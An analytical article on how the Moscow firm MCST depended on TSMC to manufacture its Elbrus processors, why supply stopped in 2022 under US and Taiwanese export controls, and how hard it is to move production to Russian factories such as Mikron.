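# Elbrus processors, TSMC and the 2022 halt in supply

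## How Elbrus processors came to be made in Taiwan

Elbrus is a family of microprocessors that the Moscow company MCST designs for servers, desktop computers and embedded systems, mostly for Russian state and military customers. MCST is fabless, meaning it pays another firm to make its chips. From around 2010 until early 2022, that firm was nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, or foundry. TSMC stopped supplying MCST after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

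Engineers at the Lebedev Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Engineering, which dates from 1948, built the Soviet Elbrus supercomputers. A group of the institute's specialists founded MCST in 1992, and Alexander Kim ran the company from then until January 2026, according to www1.ru (2026). MCST stands for Moscow Center of SPARC Technologies. SPARC is a processor architecture from the American firm Sun Microsystems, for which MCST did design work in the 1990s. *РОССИЙСКИЙ ПРОЦЕССР «ЭЛЬБРУС»* (Gorshenin, 2021), a slide deck on MCST's products, dates the company's first microprocessor, a SPARC chip, to 2001 and its first Elbrus chip to 2007.

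Elbrus chips use MCST's own instruction set. While a program runs, most modern processors work out which operations they can carry out at the same time. On Elbrus, the compiler does this beforehand and packs the operations into one very long instruction. MCST also writes the compiler and its own version of the operating system, so a customer who distrusts foreign technology can get most of the stack from one Russian supplier.

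The armed forces are such a customer. Trushkin's *Использование аппаратно-программной платформы «Эльбрус»*, a set of MCST slides evidently from 2021, lists air-defence missile systems, missile early warning, naval command systems and military aircraft among the uses. His civilian examples are more than 400 Elbrus servers at the Interior Ministry, which process traffic-camera video in every region, and a data centre for passport and visa documents.

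### From a design to a delivered chip

TSMC made the Elbrus-8SV, an eight-core server chip, on a 28 nm process. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser circuits.

MCST's engineers first design the processor's architecture and logic, including how many cores it has, what each core does in a clock cycle, and how the cores share memory. They can do this work and simulate the result in Moscow without a foundry's help.

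The physical design ties the chip to TSMC. Software has to place about 3.5 billion transistors and the wires between them, and the layout must obey TSMC's design rules, the foundry's geometric and electrical requirements for that particular process. MCST owns the resulting layout, but it fits only TSMC's process. Urusov (2023), in *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard*, judges that moving such a chip to another producer is only marginally easier than developing a new one.

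Tape-out is the handover of the finished design to the foundry. The foundry turns the layout into masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. The customer pays for the masks, but they normally stay at the foundry and would be of little use to a plant with a different process.

The foundry uses the masks to build up the circuits, layer by layer, on wafers, which are silicon discs that each hold many copies of a chip. Customers order by the wafer. *Russian Microprocessors of the Elbrus Architecture Series for Servers and Supercomputers* (Kim, Bychkov and colleagues, 2015) gives the 8SV an area of 435 square millimetres, so a standard 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 130 of them, including defective ones. MCST tests the few working chips from the first wafers, called engineering samples, before it orders in volume. If the samples show a fault, MCST corrects the layout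 and the foundry has to remake some of the masks. TSMC controls the schedule throughout and holds the wafers until it ships them.

A separate contractor usually then saws the wafer into chips and mounts each one in a package with electrical contacts. Russia had several such contractors, and Dzyubanenko and Belyakov (2022), in *Локализация корпусирования интегральных схем в России*, a trade-journal article on moving chip packaging to Russia, saw no technical obstacle to doing the work there. Both worked for GS Nanotech, which sells packaging, and wanted the state to make Russian packaging compulsory. Still, their complaint that the Russian plants stood partly idle suggests that designers were sending much of this work abroad.

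The packaged chips then go through final testing, which MCST can do or supervise itself, and on to the makers of boards and computers. If the wafers or packaged chips come from abroad, the exporting country's government also has a say in whether they can be shipped. MCST could halt a chip at any stage by withdrawing its order, but after tape-out it could not move production forward on its own.

None of this is peculiar to Russia. Nvidia, AMD and Apple are fabless too, and also depend on TSMC.

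### The chips and who made them

The table lists the main processors. Their Russian names use the Cyrillic letter С, so the 8S, 8SV and 16S often appear in English as the 8C, 8CB and 16C.

| Chip | Year | Cores | Clock speed | Process node | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbrus-2S+ | 2011 | 2, plus 4 signal-processing cores | 500 MHz | 90 nm | TSMC |
| Elbrus-4S | 2013 | 4 | 800 MHz | 65 nm | TSMC |
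| Elbrus-2SM | 2014 | 2 | 300 MHz | 90 nm | Mikron |
| Elbrus-8S | 2015 | 8 | 1.3 GHz | 28 nm | TSMC |
| Elbrus-8SV | 2018 | 8 | 1.5 GHz | 28 nm | TSMC |
| R2000 (SPARC) | 2018 | 8 | 2.0 GHz | 28 nm | TSMC |
| Elbrus-16S | 2020 | 16 | 2.0 GHz | 16 nm | TSMC |
| Elbrus-2S3 | 2021 (in testing) | 2 | 2.0 GHz | 16 nm | TSMC |

The years in the table mark samples or first appearance. Volume production came later or, for the last two chips, had not clearly begun by 2022. The figures for the 2S+, 4S, 8S and 8SV come from a September 2015 presentation by Kim and colleagues, when the dates for the two eight-core chips were still plans. Kim and colleagues name TSMC as the maker of the 4S, while some online references list Mikron, a chip maker in Zelenograd near Moscow. Their account is better evidence because it comes from MCST, the customer. The R2000 row follows Trushkin's 2025 slides, *Создание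 решений на платформе Эльбрус и ОС Нейтрино*, except for the manufacturer, which the slides omit.

TSMC also made the companion chip that Elbrus server processors before the 16S needed to connect to disks, networks and other devices. It made the first generation of this chip at 130 nm and the second at 65 nm.

### Why the work went abroad

Urusov calls the arrangement a historical necessity. The Soviet semiconductor industry was already behind the West's when the Soviet Union broke up, and the break-up left a microelectronics institute in Kyiv, the Rodon factory in Ivano-Frankivsk and the Integral plant in Minsk outside Russia. Most of what remained inside Russia soon stagnated or closed. The survivors could make microcontrollers and specialised military and industrial parts, but not general-purpose server processors comparable to Intel's or AMD's. Mikron's most advanced process was 90 nm,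 and the 2SM is the only chip in the table made at a Russian plant.

In 2019 Yuri Borisov, then a deputy prime minister, called it "stupid" to think that Russia had an effective microchip industry, according to the Defense News article *Russian microchip maker eyes Taiwan exit in response to sanctions*.

MCST's own specifications show the gains from finer processes. The 2S+ could perform at most 28 billion single-precision calculations a second and drew 25 watts. For the 16S, Gorshenin gives 1,500 billion at about 110 watts, or about twelve times as many calculations per watt. Part of the gain comes from better core design, since the later cores do more in each clock cycle. But sixteen of those cores, with their memory controllers and about 12 billion transistors, would not have fitted on a chip of practical size at 90 nm.

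Customers also wanted more performance. In 2021 Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, tested servers with eight-core, 28 nm Elbrus processors and concluded that they did not meet its requirements. Gorshenin describes MCST's plans for a successor with 32 or more cores on a process of 7 nm or below, which would have tied the company to one of the very few foundries able to offer such a process.

### What counted as a Russian processor

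A processor made in a Taiwanese factory could still count as Russian in state purchasing. The main legal text is Government Decree No. 719 of July 2015, on confirming that goods are of Russian production. *Обзор отечественных микросхем, соответствующих 719 постановлению*, an overview by Milandr, another Russian chip designer, explains that the decree is meant to give products the state recognises as domestic preference over imports in public purchasing. The state keeps a register of these products.

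The decree had two levels for chips, which Dzyubanenko and Belyakov describe as they stood in early 2022. A first-level chip needed a Russian designer, a Russian factory to make the silicon, and a Russian plant to package and test it. For the second level, only design and testing had to take place in Russia. The register contained second-level chips fit to be the main processor of a modern computer, but no first-level ones.

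The place of manufacture affected a chip's grade, but not whether it counted as Russian. Under the draft points system for computers then being discussed, the grade would not have affected the processor's score either, because a chip of either grade could earn the maximum. Gorshenin says that, for customers, a register entry means the processor is domestic and "the topology belongs to us", topology being the layout. The same principle still applied after the halt. In July 2025 a chip qualified if its developers had worked in Russia and a Russian legal entity held the rights, according to www1.ru's *Ministry of Industry and Trade Tightens Requirements for Russian Microchips* (2025), although the ministry was by then planning to reserve the top score for production entirely inside the country.

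There was a reasonable case for the definition, because a buyer worried about hidden functions or foreign licences is better protected when the designer is Russian and holds the source files, wherever the factory stands. But even the design was not fully independent. Gorshenin advertises a microarchitecture free of foreign licensed blocks, yet his specification for the 2S3 includes graphics from the British firm Imagination and video circuits from Google. Owning a layout also doesn't entitle a company to a foundry's capacity. Dzyubanenko and Belyakov mentioned that Russian firms might lose access to foreign packaging contractors, but they proposed moving packaging to Russia. Silicon manufacturing, which Russia could not replace, would have stayed abroad.

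MCST's market depended on the definition. Dzyubanenko and Belyakov cite an estimate that Russian-made equipment had about 6% of a domestic computer market worth more than 500 billion roubles. From 2022, every computer on the register was supposed to contain a Russian processor. In June 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Trade proposed delaying this until 2023 and dropping the requirement to assemble system boards in Russia. MCST and three other designers, Baikal Electronics, Elvis and NTC Module, appealed to the government to keep the rules unchanged. UniPro's *Russian Chip Manufacturers Sound the Alarm* (2021) openly sides with the designers, since UniPro writes software for Elbrus, but it also mentions that the state was subsidising up to 70% of their costs.

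The argument was still going on when the war began. At the turn of the year the ministry was planning to make state buyers reject bids for equipment with foreign processors, according to a Kommersant report summarised in NIIET's *Дайджест информационных ресурсов* (2022). In January 2022 Kim wrote to government officials to protest against another attempt to loosen the rules, this one affecting a requirement due in 2023. Defense News, relying on the business daily RBC, reports that he objected because the change would let companies use foreign-made motherboards, which come with foreign-made chips. The requirement was to use "Russian-made" microchips, according to Defense News, but for Elbrus that can only have meant Russian-designed, since the same article says TSMC produced them. Kim was defending a protected market for a product that Russia could not manufacture, and TSMC stopped making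 it about a month later.

### How far the 16-core chip had got

At that point, MCST most needed the Elbrus-16S from TSMC. The chip had twice as many cores as the 8SV and added full hardware support for virtualisation, which data centres rely on to run many separate systems on one server.

MCST showed the first engineering sample in October 2020. The company had the Elbrus version of Linux running on a prototype server and expected the chip to be ready for mass production by late 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian Company Tapes Out 16-Core Elbrus CPU*. In March 2021 Gorshenin still labelled his benchmark results as coming from an engineering sample. Trushkin's slides from later that year list the chip as in testing, with tests due to end in 2021 and series production to follow in 2022. The schedule had slipped by some months before any sanctions applied. The two-core Elbrus-2S3,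 on the same 16 nm process, was also in testing and due for series production in 2022.

It is less certain whether MCST had received the 16S in any volume by February 2022. www1.ru's *"Elbrus" is back in service* (2026) reports that deliveries of both chips stopped in 2022 and have since "resumed", which implies that some 16S chips had been delivered. But MCST's own timetable makes it unlikely that the company had received more than samples and small test batches, and the 16S had still not reached the market in 2023. According to Urusov, Baikal's 16 nm server processor, which TSMC was also to make, never reached mass production either.

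## The 2022 halt and the chips that did not arrive

TSMC stopped selling to its Russian customers on 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion began. The most important restriction at that point was American. Taiwan's detailed limits and the American measures naming MCST came later, so they can't have caused the halt, but they made it much harder to reverse.

### How an American rule reached a Taiwanese factory

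An Elbrus processor could go from Taiwan to Russia without entering the United States, so ordinary American export controls did not cover it. The US regulates such trade with foreign direct product rules, which extend its export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, added two such rules, one for Russia as a whole and one for Russian military users. They took effect on 24 February.

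The country-wide rule put a foreign-made item under American control if the item, the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant was the direct product of certain American software or technology. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains the rule in *Broad New Export Controls Imposed on Russia*.

Leading foundries can hardly avoid the second test, because their production lines, including TSMC's, rely on American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. A wafer from such a line could therefore need an American licence before it went to Russia, whoever had designed the circuit. MCST's ownership of the layout made Elbrus a Russian product in state purchasing, but it did not affect whether the chips needed a licence.

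The US government described the restrictions as Russia-wide and put semiconductors first on its list of affected goods, according to Argus Media's *US, Taiwan chip sectors take stock of Russia sanctions* (2022). Some trade coverage interpreted them more narrowly, including Data Center Dynamics' *Intel and AMD halt chip sales to Russia*, which said they technically appeared to cover only chips with military or dual uses. Even the narrower interpretation would have offered MCST little relief, because its own slides advertised Elbrus for air-defence missiles and naval command systems.

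### TSMC's decision

Bradbury's *AMD, Intel and TSMC reportedly block chip sales to Russia* cites reports that TSMC told Russian companies on the Friday that it would suspend sales. The suspension also covered third parties known to supply Russia, according to a Washington Post story summarised in AppleInsider's *TSMC, Intel, AMD halt shipments to Russia as part of US sanctions*. This ruled out the obvious workaround of buying through a distributor.

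The Post's unnamed source said TSMC was holding back sales while it studied the sanctions, so the company seems to have stopped before working out the details. In public it said only that it would comply with the new export control rules. Data Center Dynamics reports that TSMC told its Russian partners the reason was Taiwanese sanctions. Taiwan joined the international sanctions on 25 February but didn't publish a list of controlled goods for Russia until April. The American rule was already in force, so it is the more likely cause, though TSMC could also see that Taiwan was moving towards its own controls.

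TSMC had little commercial reason to test the restrictions, because Russia accounted for less than 0.1% of global chip purchases, according to an estimate by the American industry association that Bradbury cites.

A week later, the US explicitly restricted exports to MCST. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Further Imposition of Sanctions Against Russia With the Addition of Certain Entities* (2022), which took effect on 3 March, added 91 people and organisations to the Entity List, a register of parties to whom exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. MCST is listed as "MCST Lebedev", but its aliases include Moscow Center of SPARC Technologies. The rule also added Baikal, Elvis and NTC Module, so it covered all four of the designers who had appealed together to the Russian government in 2021.

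Exporters need a licence to supply MCST with anything subject to American export rules, and the agency reviews applications under a "policy of denial". The stated ground is support for Russia's military, security services or defence research. Goods already on a carrier on 3 March were exempt, but only if they had not needed a licence before that date. Chips still in a Taiwanese warehouse did not qualify. Chips already on their way probably didn't either, because they would have needed a licence under the earlier February rule.

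### Taiwan's limits, and the 16S as an example

Taiwan issued its first list of Russia-related export controls on 6 April 2022, though press accounts usually date the restrictions to June. The list named 57 items in categories such as electronics, computers and avionics, according to *Taiwan Issues List of Russia-related Export Controls* by the Taiwan-based lawyers Tsai and Chen. An exporter without a licence had to sign a statement for customs that the shipment contained none of these items. Violators risked a fine of up to NT$3 million, about US$102,000, or the loss of their trading licence for up to a year, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Sanctions in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War*. TSMC was large enough that only the suspension would have been a significant penalty.

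Taiwan extended its controls to Belarus in May. On 1 June the Ministry of Economic Affairs published a list for both Russia and Belarus. The Kyiv Independent's *Taiwan bans exports of all high-tech chips to Russia, Belarus* says Belarus was included because it might help Russia get round the ban. The limits on processors became widely known with this list.

The FPS Review's *Taiwan Export Ban Restricts Russia and Belarus* gives the fullest wording of the limits. One is a clock frequency above 25 MHz. Another is performance of at least 5 gigaflops (5 billion calculations a second), combined with an arithmetic unit at least 32 bits wide. A third covers connections that let several processors work in parallel, at 2.5 megabytes a second.

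The Elbrus-16S runs at 2,000 MHz, 80 times the clock limit. Its peak of 1,500 gigaflops in single precision is 300 times the performance limit. In double precision, where each number uses twice as many bits, the peak is about half that, or roughly 150 times the limit. The chip also handles 64-bit numbers, and its links to other processors carry gigabytes a second.

It is less clear whether a chip had to exceed one limit or several. Shilov, in *Russia's CPU Substitution Plan Hits a Snag*, joins the limits with "and/or". Thubron, in *Taiwan export ban limits Russia and Belarus*, treats the clock and performance limits as separate, so a chip over either one could not go to Russia. Thubron's reading is probably right. The American control list's entry for microprocessors, 3A991, has the same thresholds and covers a chip that exceeds any one of them. Taiwan's official list, at least in its 2024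 edition, uses American-style classification numbers. The 16S is covered under either reading because it exceeds every limit.

Whether the clock limit alone was enough to block an export matters a little more for MCST's older designs, because if it was, MCST could not have fallen back on any of them. The limit was 25 MHz, a speed Intel's 486 already reached when it went on sale in 1989. The Elbrus-2S+ of 2011 runs at 500 MHz, or 20 times the limit. Even the Elbrus-2SM, which Mikron made in Russia, would have been too fast to import from Taiwan, since its 300 MHz clock is 12 times the limit.

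Taiwan again expanded its list of export controls on Russia and Belarus on 4 January 2023 (OCAC News, *MOEA expands list of export control items to Russia and Belarus*, 2023), but by then the change made no practical difference to Elbrus.

### The September sanctions

Meduza's *Foreign manufacturers stop delivering ‘Russian’ Baikal and Elbrus microchips to Russia* says that the US sanctioned MCST and Baikal in mid-September 2022, and a Department of State (2025) notice gives the date as 15 September. The legal basis was section 1(a)(i) of Executive Order 14024, which was issued in April 2021 and allows the government to sanction companies for operating in certain sectors of the Russian economy. The notice places MCST in the technology sector and Baikal in electronics.

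The Entity List restricts what exporters may send to MCST, while the September designation freezes any MCST property under American jurisdiction and generally forbids Americans to deal with the company. After the designation, a foreign supplier willing to ignore the export rules would also have had trouble taking payment in dollars, since dollar transfers normally pass through American banks.

The sanctions imposed the same day also covered Aquarius, a large Russian computer maker, and a company in the Yadro group, which makes servers. These firms might have put Russian processors into finished machines. But TSMC had stopped supplying MCST almost seven months earlier, and Meduza's mention of the September sanctions alongside the missing deliveries doesn't show that the sanctions caused them.

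### Orders, unfinished wafers and finished chips

MCST's largest long-term loss was the ability to place new orders. It still owned the designs of the 16S and 2S3, but it had no one to manufacture them.

Switching foundries did not avoid the American rule, because it applied to any plant with the relevant American equipment. Urusov recounts that in March 2022 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, threatened to essentially shut down SMIC, China's leading foundry, if it supplied Russia. In October the US barred American companies and citizens from helping Chinese firms make chips at 16 nm or finer, the class of process the 16S needs. Urusov expected Chinese companies to comply because they had seen what American sanctions did to Huawei.

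MCST may also have lost partly made wafers. A wafer typically spends two to three months or more in the factory on processes like these, so wafers that TSMC started for MCST after about the beginning of December 2021 could still have been in production when sales stopped. TSMC could finish and store them or scrap them, but it couldn't usefully hand them to another foundry. If MCST had paid in advance, as small customers often do, its money was also stuck at TSMC.

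The most galling loss was the finished chips, which only had to be shipped. The export rules apply at the point of shipment, so in March they covered even chips that TSMC had completed in January, regardless of who owned them. TSMC could not easily sell the chips to anyone else, because there is almost no demand outside Russia for a processor with MCST's own instruction set.

Such a stranded batch could have been a serious loss for MCST even if it was physically small and hardly noticeable to TSMC. If a wafer holds about 130 Elbrus-8SV chips and half of them work, 10,000 good processors would take about 154 wafers, which would fill just over six of the 25-wafer boxes that foundries use.

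### What the minister counted

The best-known evidence that finished chips stayed abroad comes from Maksut Shadayev, Russia's minister of digital development, who spoke to members of parliament in December 2022. Shilov, citing the business daily Kommersant, gives Shadayev's figures for the year as 15,000 PCs and 8,000 servers with Elbrus or Baikal processors. Meduza reports the same total of 23,000 but includes data-storage systems, so the 8,000 may include some storage systems.

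Shadayev said there would have been "a lot more" if batches of Elbrus and Baikal chips that had been "ordered and produced" had also arrived. In a remark that Shilov takes from RBC, he said that foreign manufacturers had refused to fulfil orders in 2022, and had refused even to ship chips they had already made. He gave no number in these accounts for the unfilled orders or the finished chips, and he did not separate Elbrus from Baikal.

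Shadayev had a reason to blame foreign factories, because he was explaining a disappointing result to parliament. Still, I see no strong reason to doubt the central claim, which fits Urusov's account that TSMC halted supplies of finished products almost immediately. The phrase "a lot more" is vague and could mean anything from a few thousand machines to several times the total.

His figures suggest that probably between 23,000 and 47,000 processors, counting both families together, went into machines that year. The lower number assumes one processor per machine. The higher assumes that all 8,000 servers had four, the most an Elbrus server takes, and that the other machines had one each.

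Nearly all of those chips must have left TSMC before the halt, unless some came through unreported channels. Russian companies therefore had a usable stock when supply stopped, either as loose processors or already mounted on boards. That would explain why sales of Russian-designed computers continued through 2022 instead of ending in the spring. Because such a stock delays the visible effect of a halt, 2022 output is a poor guide to what MCST could deliver afterwards.

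### Baikal's numbers, for scale

Baikal used the same foundry and faced the same restrictions, and its management disclosed more about quantities. The company's chief said the halt had left more than 150,000 chips undelivered, while about 60,000 had arrived. By those figures, Russia received fewer than three in ten of the Baikal chips.

A later total for Baikal is 85,000 chips received, rather than 60,000. The lower figure may cover a single model or an earlier cut-off date, while the higher one could include every processor since the company began. Or some 25,000 more chips may have arrived after the first statement. The discrepancy makes little difference to the undelivered share, since 150,000 withheld chips are about 64% of the total using the higher figure and about 71% using the lower one.

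That share is not a sound estimate for Elbrus. Baikal had a desktop processor in volume production when supply stopped, and a large order for it was evidently in progress. MCST's eight-core chips were several years old by then, and its 16 nm chips had barely left testing. For the 16S, the main loss was probably production that had not started. Baikal's figures are more useful for checking Shadayev's statement, since they show that "a lot more" could plausibly have meant more chips than the industry used in the whole year.

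Baikal also had a licensing problem. Its newer chips use an architecture from the British company Arm, and Urusov explains that British sanctions of May 2022 stopped Arm from granting Baikal new licences. MCST avoided this problem for its processor cores because it could go on developing its own instruction set, although the British graphics in the 2S3 exposed it to some of the same difficulty.

### How much Elbrus was left

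None of these figures covers Elbrus alone, so any estimate of MCST's remaining stock must rest on indirect signs. One is that Elbrus prices rose in 2023, as one would expect if a seller had a fixed number of processors and no date for the next delivery. There was also demand. Urusov wrote in July 2023 that foreign desktop processors were still largely available in Russia, but server equipment had become much harder to find.

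But the price of a complete Elbrus server might have risen for other reasons. The rouble lost a good deal of its value during 2023, and sanctions made imported memory and other components more expensive. I take the increases as weak evidence of scarcity, and as no evidence of whether MCST had 1,000 chips left or 20,000.

At least some Elbrus-2S3 chips had reached Russia by the time boards using them were announced in 2024, because a manufacturer can't develop and test a board without working processors. The simplest explanation is that they came from the samples and early batches that TSMC made before the halt, which would fit the early deliveries that www1.ru's account implies. But a company needs only a few dozen chips for prototypes, and it might announce a board in the hope of finding supply later.

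## The attempt to move production to a Russian factory

In April 2022 Konstantin Trushkin, MCST's deputy general director for marketing, said that Mikron could make 90 nm processors for the company. According to ICT.Moscow's *Elbrus Processor Developer to Transfer Production from Taiwan to Russia* (2022), he said MCST could either transfer production to Mikron or set up a separate Elbrus company with no connection to it, presumably to get around the sanctions on MCST. By the end of May MCST was leaning towards Mikron.

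Interfax's *Elbrus processors developer preparing to transfer production to Zelenograd's Mikron from Taiwan* (2022) reports what Trushkin told the business daily RBC. MCST was in talks with Mikron because sanctions had cut it off from foreign factories. He said Russian technology could produce "decent processors" for critical information infrastructure, information security and other markets. He does not name a model or give a performance figure in either account. Some buyers in those markets will accept a slow chip if it comes from a Russian factory, so his claim was weaker than the headlines about moving Elbrus production implied.

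An unnamed source in the IT market told RBC that the transfer would take at least a year and cost several billion roubles, and that the resulting chips would suit "at best" thin clients (simple terminals that rely on a server), cash registers and some custom uses. A former government official told Defense News that Russia could make chips for travel cards and not much else. A Russian analyst quoted in the same article thought Mikron could keep the defence sector supplied, though with worse chips.

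Little seems to have come of the plan. In December 2022, seven months after the RBC report, the digital development minister admitted that Russia had no facilities of its own for making these processors, according to Meduza. According to www1.ru, the 16 nm chips that arrived in 2026 came from an unnamed foreign country.

### Why MCST could not send Mikron its existing layouts

MCST could take its description of the processor's logic to Mikron. The description is a kind of program that specifies what each part of the chip does in every clock cycle. Most of it doesn't depend on a particular factory, but nearly every later step does.

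Design software first translates the logic into standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job, such as storing a bit or comparing two signals. The cells come from a library designed for one manufacturing process. Mikron's equipment can't reproduce the dimensions, voltages and delays of TSMC's 16 nm cells, so MCST would have to translate the logic again using Mikron's library.

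The on-chip memory needs similar treatment, because its storage cells are also specific to a process. It is harder to move the circuits that generate the clock signal and drive the fast links to memory chips and other processors. These depend on the exact electrical behaviour of the transistors, so engineers have to redesign them or buy versions made for Mikron's process, if anyone sells them.

The software then places these parts and wires them together according to Mikron's design rules. If a signal takes too long to get from one part to another, the engineers must shorten the path, change the logic or lower the clock speed. After that, MCST would still need new masks, engineering samples and testing.

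This is why Urusov judges that switching producers is only marginally easier than developing a new chip. He may be somewhat too pessimistic about a move between similar processes, since MCST would keep its tested logic, compiler and operating system. He is probably about right about a move from 16 nm to 90 nm, because the existing logic would not fit on the chip and MCST would have to redesign the processor as well as the layout.

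### Two 90 nm chips compared

MCST had already designed an Elbrus processor for a Russian factory, Mikron. TSMC made the Elbrus-2S+ of 2011 on its 90 nm process, and the Elbrus-2SM of 2014 was a related design for Mikron's 90 nm process.

| | Elbrus-2S+ (TSMC) | Elbrus-2SM (Mikron) |
|---|---|---|
| Elbrus cores | 2 | 2 |
| Signal-processing cores | 4 | none |
| Clock speed | 500 MHz | 300 MHz |
| Peak of the Elbrus cores, single precision | 16 billion calculations a second | 9.6 billion |
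| Transistors | 368 million | over 300 million |
| Core voltage | 1.0 V | 1.2 V |

On both chips, the two Elbrus cores can together do 32 single-precision calculations per clock cycle, so the 40% drop in their peak performance comes entirely from the 2SM's lower clock speed. The 2SM also lacks the 2S+'s signal-processing cores, so its total peak performance is about two-thirds lower than the 28 billion calculations per second that Kim and colleagues give for the 2S+.

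The difference in clock speed can't all be put down to worse manufacturing at Mikron. MCST had to draw a new layout, and it may have rated the 2SM cautiously so that more chips would pass testing. The voltages also suggest that the two chips were made on different kinds of 90 nm process. A supply of 1.2 volts is typical of low-leakage versions, whose transistors waste less power when idle but switch more slowly. But leaving out four cores should have made a fast clock easier to reach, as should MCST's three additional years of experience.

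The 2SM is also weak evidence that Mikron could produce Elbrus chips in quantity. MCST announced pilot production of boards with the chip in December 2014, but by some accounts quality problems kept Mikron from ever starting series production. If so, the 2022 plan would have required Mikron to achieve series production after failing to do so with a chip that had only two cores.

### A 16-core chip at 90 nm

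There was a simpler reason the factory could not make the Elbrus-16S: the chip would have been too large. The 2S+ measures 17.2 by 16.8 mm, or 289 square millimetres, and has about 1.27 million transistors per square millimetre. According to Tom's Hardware, the 16S has 12 billion transistors. At the density of the 2S+, they would take up about 9,400 square millimetres.

A lithography tool, the machine that projects a mask's pattern onto the wafer, can normally expose at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres, at once. The 16S would need eleven times that area. A square chip of that size would be 97 mm on a side, and only one would fit on a 200 mm wafer, the size Mikron uses.

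The density is a rough guide because memory packs more tightly than logic, and a different mix of the two would change the result. But even if MCST had doubled the density, the chip would still have covered more than five full exposure fields.

Designers can get around the exposure limit by splitting a processor into several smaller chips in one package, but this wouldn't have reduced the total amount of silicon or the power. The 2S+ draws 25 watts, and scaling that up by the number of transistors gives about 800 watts for the 16S, at a quarter of its intended clock speed. MCST's 16 nm version of the 16S draws about 110 watts.

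At the same density, the largest chip Mikron could have made at 90 nm, filling a full exposure field, would have held about 1.1 billion transistors. The eight-core 8SV has about 3.5 billion, so it would not have fitted either. The four-core Elbrus-4S of 2013, with 986 million, would have just fitted at about 775 square millimetres. But larger chips are more likely to contain a defect, and few of that size would have worked. A new processor for Mikron would realistically have had two cores, or perhaps four very simple ones.

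### Plans for finer Russian processes

MCST therefore needed a better Russian factory, which Russia has long been promising. In February 2014 Mikron announced that it would start series production at 65 nm that year. It had made test chips, but ten years later 90 nm was still the finest process in mass production in Russia.

Angstrem, another Zelenograd chip maker, did far worse with a less ambitious project. In 2008 it guaranteed a loan of 815 million euros for a factory that was to make processors, smart cards and electronic passports at 110–130 nm. The project failed, and claims grew to 1.3 billion euros, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse*. At the time of that report, Angstrem still had 236.3 billion roubles of this debt and annual revenue of 4.1 billion. Urusov notes that American restrictions from 2016 had also made it much harder for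 the company to service its equipment.

Current plans go well beyond 65 nm. Trushkin hopes that Russian 28 nm factories will appear between 2028 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia on track to manufacture 28nm chips in domestic fabs by 2030*. A plan from June 2026 makes that look optimistic. Dexter (2026) reported in *В России планируют производство 28-нанометровых чипов*, for the news site iXBT, that the planned plant would first make chips at 55–40 nm and move to 28 nm five years later. Even if such a plant opened in 2027, it would not reach 28 nm until 2032.

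Russian lithography is much further behind. Dexter also reported that the first series-built Russian machine, which can make 350 nm chips, was due to reach its customer in December 2026. In *Россия и Белоруссия совместно создали литограф для производства 130-нанометровых чипов*, Dexter (2026) reports that Russia and Belarus together developed the next machine, for 130 nm chips, and a laser specially for it. The Zelenograd company ZNTC was testing a 130 nm machine, evidently the same one, in October. In *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool*, Shilov (2026) considers volume production unlikely before 2029. So by the time Trushkin hopes to have 28 nm factories, Russia may only just be building its own machines for a process coarser than the one Mikron already has.

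Any Russian factory at 65 or 28 nm will therefore depend on foreign machines for the foreseeable future. Tom's Hardware reports that Russia smuggles in spare parts and older lithography systems from the PAS 5500 series, made by the Dutch company ASML. Some versions can make features of 90 nm and below. But factories normally make 28 nm chips with later machines that focus the light through water, and these are harder to get and to keep running without the manufacturer's help. According to *В России готовится к запуску новое производство чипов* (CNews, 2026), a planned chip plant at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan, was looking in August 2026 for specialists to set up foreign equipment, including ASML machines.

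The state is also paying for other parts of the production line. Russia has built an electron-beam machine for making masks, which CNews describes as suitable for 150 nm designs. The Belarusian company Planar is developing mask-making equipment for 90–65 nm, most of it due in 2026 and the last piece in 2027. *Чипы без ASML* (Dexter, 2026) cites a consultant who says that Planar has the main expertise, while Russia orders the equipment, integrates it and pays for it. This equipment could meet a 65 nm factory's need for masks, but the factory would also need a lithography machine that can print from them.

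Materials are a further weakness. Rostec, the state defence conglomerate, announced in early 2023 that it was preparing to make 150 mm and 200 mm silicon wafers, which are smaller than the 300 mm wafers used in modern 28 nm factories. Urusov could find no clear date for production.

Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said in July 2026 that Russia was working to bring the whole chip production chain into the country, according to RIA Novosti. Dexter reports a more specific goal of replacing about 70% of imported equipment and materials by 2030, with more than 240 billion roubles of funding. Even if the programme succeeds, the remaining 30% could easily include the machines a 28 nm line needs most. The budget also looks small. In 2020 Rostec estimated that modernising the country's chip industry would cost 800 billion roubles, and others in the industry expected it to cost more than a trillion,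 according to Defense News. Those estimates are higher partly because they cover factories as well as equipment development.

### What MCST could make at 28 nm

A Russian 28 nm factory could make the eight-core Elbrus-8S and 8SV, which TSMC made on a process of that class. Trushkin's *Sozdanie resheniy na platforme Elbrus i OS Neytrino* also lists two SPARC processors at 28 nm, the R2000 and the R2000+. MCST would still need to redraw each chip's layout for the new factory, but the logic would fit, and the chips could perform about as well as the TSMC versions if the Russian process were good enough.

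The 16S would not fit in a single exposure field in its present form. At the 8SV's density of about 8 million transistors per square millimetre, it would cover nearly 1,500 square millimetres, or about 1.7 exposure fields. MCST would have to split it into two chips or remove a large part of it.

The two-core 2S3 is a better candidate. The R2000+ also has two cores, runs at 2 GHz and includes 3D graphics, all at 28 nm and under 10 watts. An Elbrus core has a different design, so a 28 nm 2S3 might not reach the same speed, but the R2000+ example makes a useful version plausible.

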